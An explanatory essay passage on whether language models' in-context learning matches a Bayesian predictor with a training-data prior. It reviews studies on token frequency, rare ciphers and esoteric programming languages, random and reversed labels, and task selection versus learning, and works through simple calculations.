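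GPT-J is an open model trained on the Pile, so researchers can search its training data. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a study by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J's accuracy at arithmetic and unit conversion was highly correlated with how often the numbers and units in a question appear in the Pile. The correlation held even when "#" replaced the multiplication sign, so that the model had to infer the operation from examples. The post suggests that familiar terms help a model identify the task. But the correlation could also arise because the model was trained on more calculations with those numbers, or because common numbers are easier to multiply. A Bayesian account predicts, more specifically, that the model should need fewer examples to identify the operation when the terms are familiar.

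### How much of the effect remains

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it on some of the same tasks. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap between the least and most probable outputs was slightly wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

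Task frequency had a much weaker effect. On five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and the rare version. When the tasks were harder, for example when every word to be sorted began with the letter i, o1 did worse on the rare version. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, the rare version, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens.

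Other tests point the same way, though less clearly. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o handled a shift of 12 better on natural text than on random strings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that o4-mini, a reasoning model, outperformed GPT-4o most clearly on Atbash, a cipher similar to the shift cipher but rarer in training text. Models did badly on the Bacon cipher, which is also rare. Rarity may not be the reason, though, because a message in that cipher takes about eight times as many tokens as the original, compared with about 2.5 times for a shift cipher.

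For models from 2026, the closest tests use obscure programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in five obscure languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages tested.

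The result is in the direction the training data would suggest, but these languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. Within the group of five, the number of projects barely predicted the best score (rank correlation 0.1). The highest score was in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, while the best score in Whitespace, which has 125, was zero.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could use tools to run their programs and correct mistakes, which removed most of the gap for the strongest models. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. On Brainfuck, both often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems instead of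 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

The strongest models therefore did well by turning a rare task into a common one. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' account, but it means a count of Brainfuck programs no longer predicts how many Brainfuck problems a model will solve. For a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts ranked the languages in the wrong order. It solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects.

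### Random labels

The training text should also affect how a model learns from examples in its prompt. If the text contains many film reviews with ratings, a Bayesian predictor starts with a strong expectation about which reviews are positive, and examples with wrong labels have to outweigh that expectation.

The random-label experiment described earlier comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave each model 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Examples whose labels were all wrong still helped, and for one model they preserved 92% of the benefit of correct examples on classification.

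A simple calculation shows what a Bayesian might do. Suppose a task has two labels, and the predictor considers two explanations of the examples. Either the labels follow the usual rule with 10% mistakes, or they are random. It starts out believing the usual rule is 1,000 times as probable. If half of the 16 labels turn out to be wrong, the evidence favours the random explanation by a factor of

(0.5 × 0.5)⁸ / (0.9 × 0.1)⁸ ≈ 3,500

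The forecast for the correct label then falls from 90% to 59%. The most probable answer is still the right one, so accuracy doesn't change. When that answer is correct, the log loss rises from 0.15 to 0.77 bits.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that random labels on film reviews barely changed the accuracy of the smaller Falcon models but clearly increased their log loss. For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, log loss rose on all nine tasks. The effect grew with the number of examples, and accuracy sometimes fell almost to the level of guessing. They point out that Min's team scored only the models' top answers, mostly with 16 examples and smaller models.

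Nobody used a corpus-derived prior to predict these results. Xie and colleagues' theory already implied that a prompt's inputs and format are evidence about the task, but the Stanford AI Lab post applied it to random labels only after Min's experiment. The theory could also have explained a large drop in accuracy, because a predictor that gave random labels a higher prior probability would have stopped using the usual rule sooner.

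### Flipped labels

Reversing every label is a better test because the examples then support a definite rule that contradicts the usual one. If a Bayesian predictor assigns the reversed rule any positive probability and treats the examples as independent evidence, it must eventually adopt that rule.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models 16 examples of each class with some or all of the labels reversed. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels would score below 50%. With every label reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers.

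Wei and colleagues note that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which should be harder to override. They found that larger models' priors were easier to override. A Bayesian can explain this by saying that larger networks come closer to the ideal predictor. But if the larger models had kept following their priors, a Bayesian could have said that those priors were stronger. We could have used the training text to choose between these explanations only if someone had calculated from it beforehand how many examples it should take to override the prior.

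Instruction tuning also made models less likely to follow reversed labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below 50%. A prior derived only from the original training text could not have predicted that difference.

Kossen and colleagues report that performance levelled off when labels contradicted what the model had learned in training, and that no prompt they tried fully solved the problem. This is evidence against a Bayesian who assumes the rule stays fixed, since that Bayesian would keep moving towards the reversed labels. A Bayesian who expected the rule to change partway through the prompt could level off, because older examples would count for less. They did find that the models relied more on examples close to the question, but they did not test whether a single rate of change would explain both results.

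More recent papers disagree about whether small models can learn reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot. The main evidence is that no answer matched both the true label and the reversed one, but by definition no answer could match both. The other figures suggest that the models were gradually switching to the reversed labels. After eight reversed examples, 52.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on one set of film reviews followed the reversed labels, and the share had risen with each increase in the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks. This held for transformers and for designs that use little or no attention, as one would expect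 if the training data matters more than the architecture.

### Selecting a task or learning one

Researchers often ask whether the examples in a prompt teach a model something new or only help it select a task it already knows. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context*, tested three answers:

- The model selects from the tasks it saw in training.
- It applies a general learning algorithm, so it can learn new tasks directly.
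- It combines familiar tasks into new ones, which they call structured task selection.

Under the first hypothesis, a model can only select tasks it already knows, so it should do no better than guessing when a fixed rule replaces the usual label words with unrelated ones. Llama 2 70B scored above 80 out of 100 on such tasks when it had enough examples, so this hypothesis failed.

If the model has a general learning algorithm, altering the inputs by a fixed rule should hurt its performance no more than altering the labels. But with altered inputs, Llama 2 did no better than guessing, however many examples it received. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples could learn the task, though only just, scoring about 50 compared with 41 for guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test: nobody knows in advance which learning algorithm a model would have acquired.

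They favour the third hypothesis. A model can judge the sentiment of a review and then rename the answer, and both steps are familiar. With altered inputs, it would first have to undo an unfamiliar change to the text. The Stanford AI Lab post had suggested before the experiment that concepts might combine in this way. But this idea doesn't specify how probable each combination is, so we can't use it to predict how many examples a model will need.

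A Bayesian's prediction would have depended on the prior. With a prior over the exact tasks in the training text, a Bayesian would have made the same wrong prediction as the first hypothesis. With a prior over combinations of tasks, a Bayesian would have predicted success with new labels and difficulty with altered inputs. Counting complete tasks in a corpus cannot determine which prior to use, because a new combination has a count of zero.

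The same issue arises in Kossen and colleagues' test of a new task, in which models had to identify which of two researchers had written each of a series of private messages. The messages could not have been in the training data, but Llama 2 did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A Bayesian with a prior over writing styles would also learn this task. In that case, selecting from the prior is a way of learning. For example, someone who infers from many flips that a coin has a bias of 0.37 has selected a value from the prior and learned something new about the coin.

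### From rankings to numbers

McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference for seven pairs of common and rare tasks, and all seven predictions were right. Coin flips would achieve this once in 128 attempts, but anyone who thinks that practice helps would have made the same predictions. Feder and Urbanke knew the prior, so they could predict a specific value. They predicted a regret of 2.299 bits, and the network's regret was 2.309. A guess drawn uniformly from 0 to 6 bits would come that close about once in 300 attempts.

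To predict a language model's behaviour this way, researchers would have to define the possible tasks and estimate how frequent each one is in the training text. They would also need the probability of each example under each task, including how often people make mistakes. Finally, they would need to know how far a network of that size falls short of the ideal predictor, which they could estimate from other tasks.

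Reversed labels show how the calculation might work. Suppose the usual rule is 10,000 times as common in the training text as the reversed one, and 10% of labels are mistakes under either rule. Each reversed example then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after n examples the odds in favour of the reversed rule are

9ⁿ / 10,000

The forecast probability of the reversed label is 15% after three examples, 42% after four, 78% after five and 89% after six. An experiment could easily show that these figures are wrong.

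Suppose the model gives the reversed label a probability of 50% only after eight examples. A researcher could make the account fit by assuming that the usual rule is initially about 43 million (9⁸) times as probable as the reversed rule. The revised account predicts 18% after seven examples and 82% after nine. If the model actually gives 48% and 52%, the researcher could make the account fit again by assuming that 40% of labels are mistakes. Revising the account is fine, because each version makes new predictions. But a result used to choose the prior can't also be evidence for that prior, and an account revised after every result has not yet predicted any of them.

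Fitting a description to some of a model's answers and testing it on others avoids this problem. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes this approach with reversed labels on financial news, while also changing the model's activations directly to encourage or discourage the reversal. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. These predictions are numerical, but their constants come from the model's behaviour rather than its training text.

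Changing the training text would be a more direct test. In the example above, making documents with reversed labels nine times as common should make the switch happen one example earlier, whatever the original odds were. Researchers could check this by training two small language models on text that differs only in how common those documents are. The prediction assumes that the effective prior changes in proportion to the data, but Panwar and colleagues found that this was not always true in regression. If the switch moved by a different amount, the experiment would measure how far the assumption is wrong for text.
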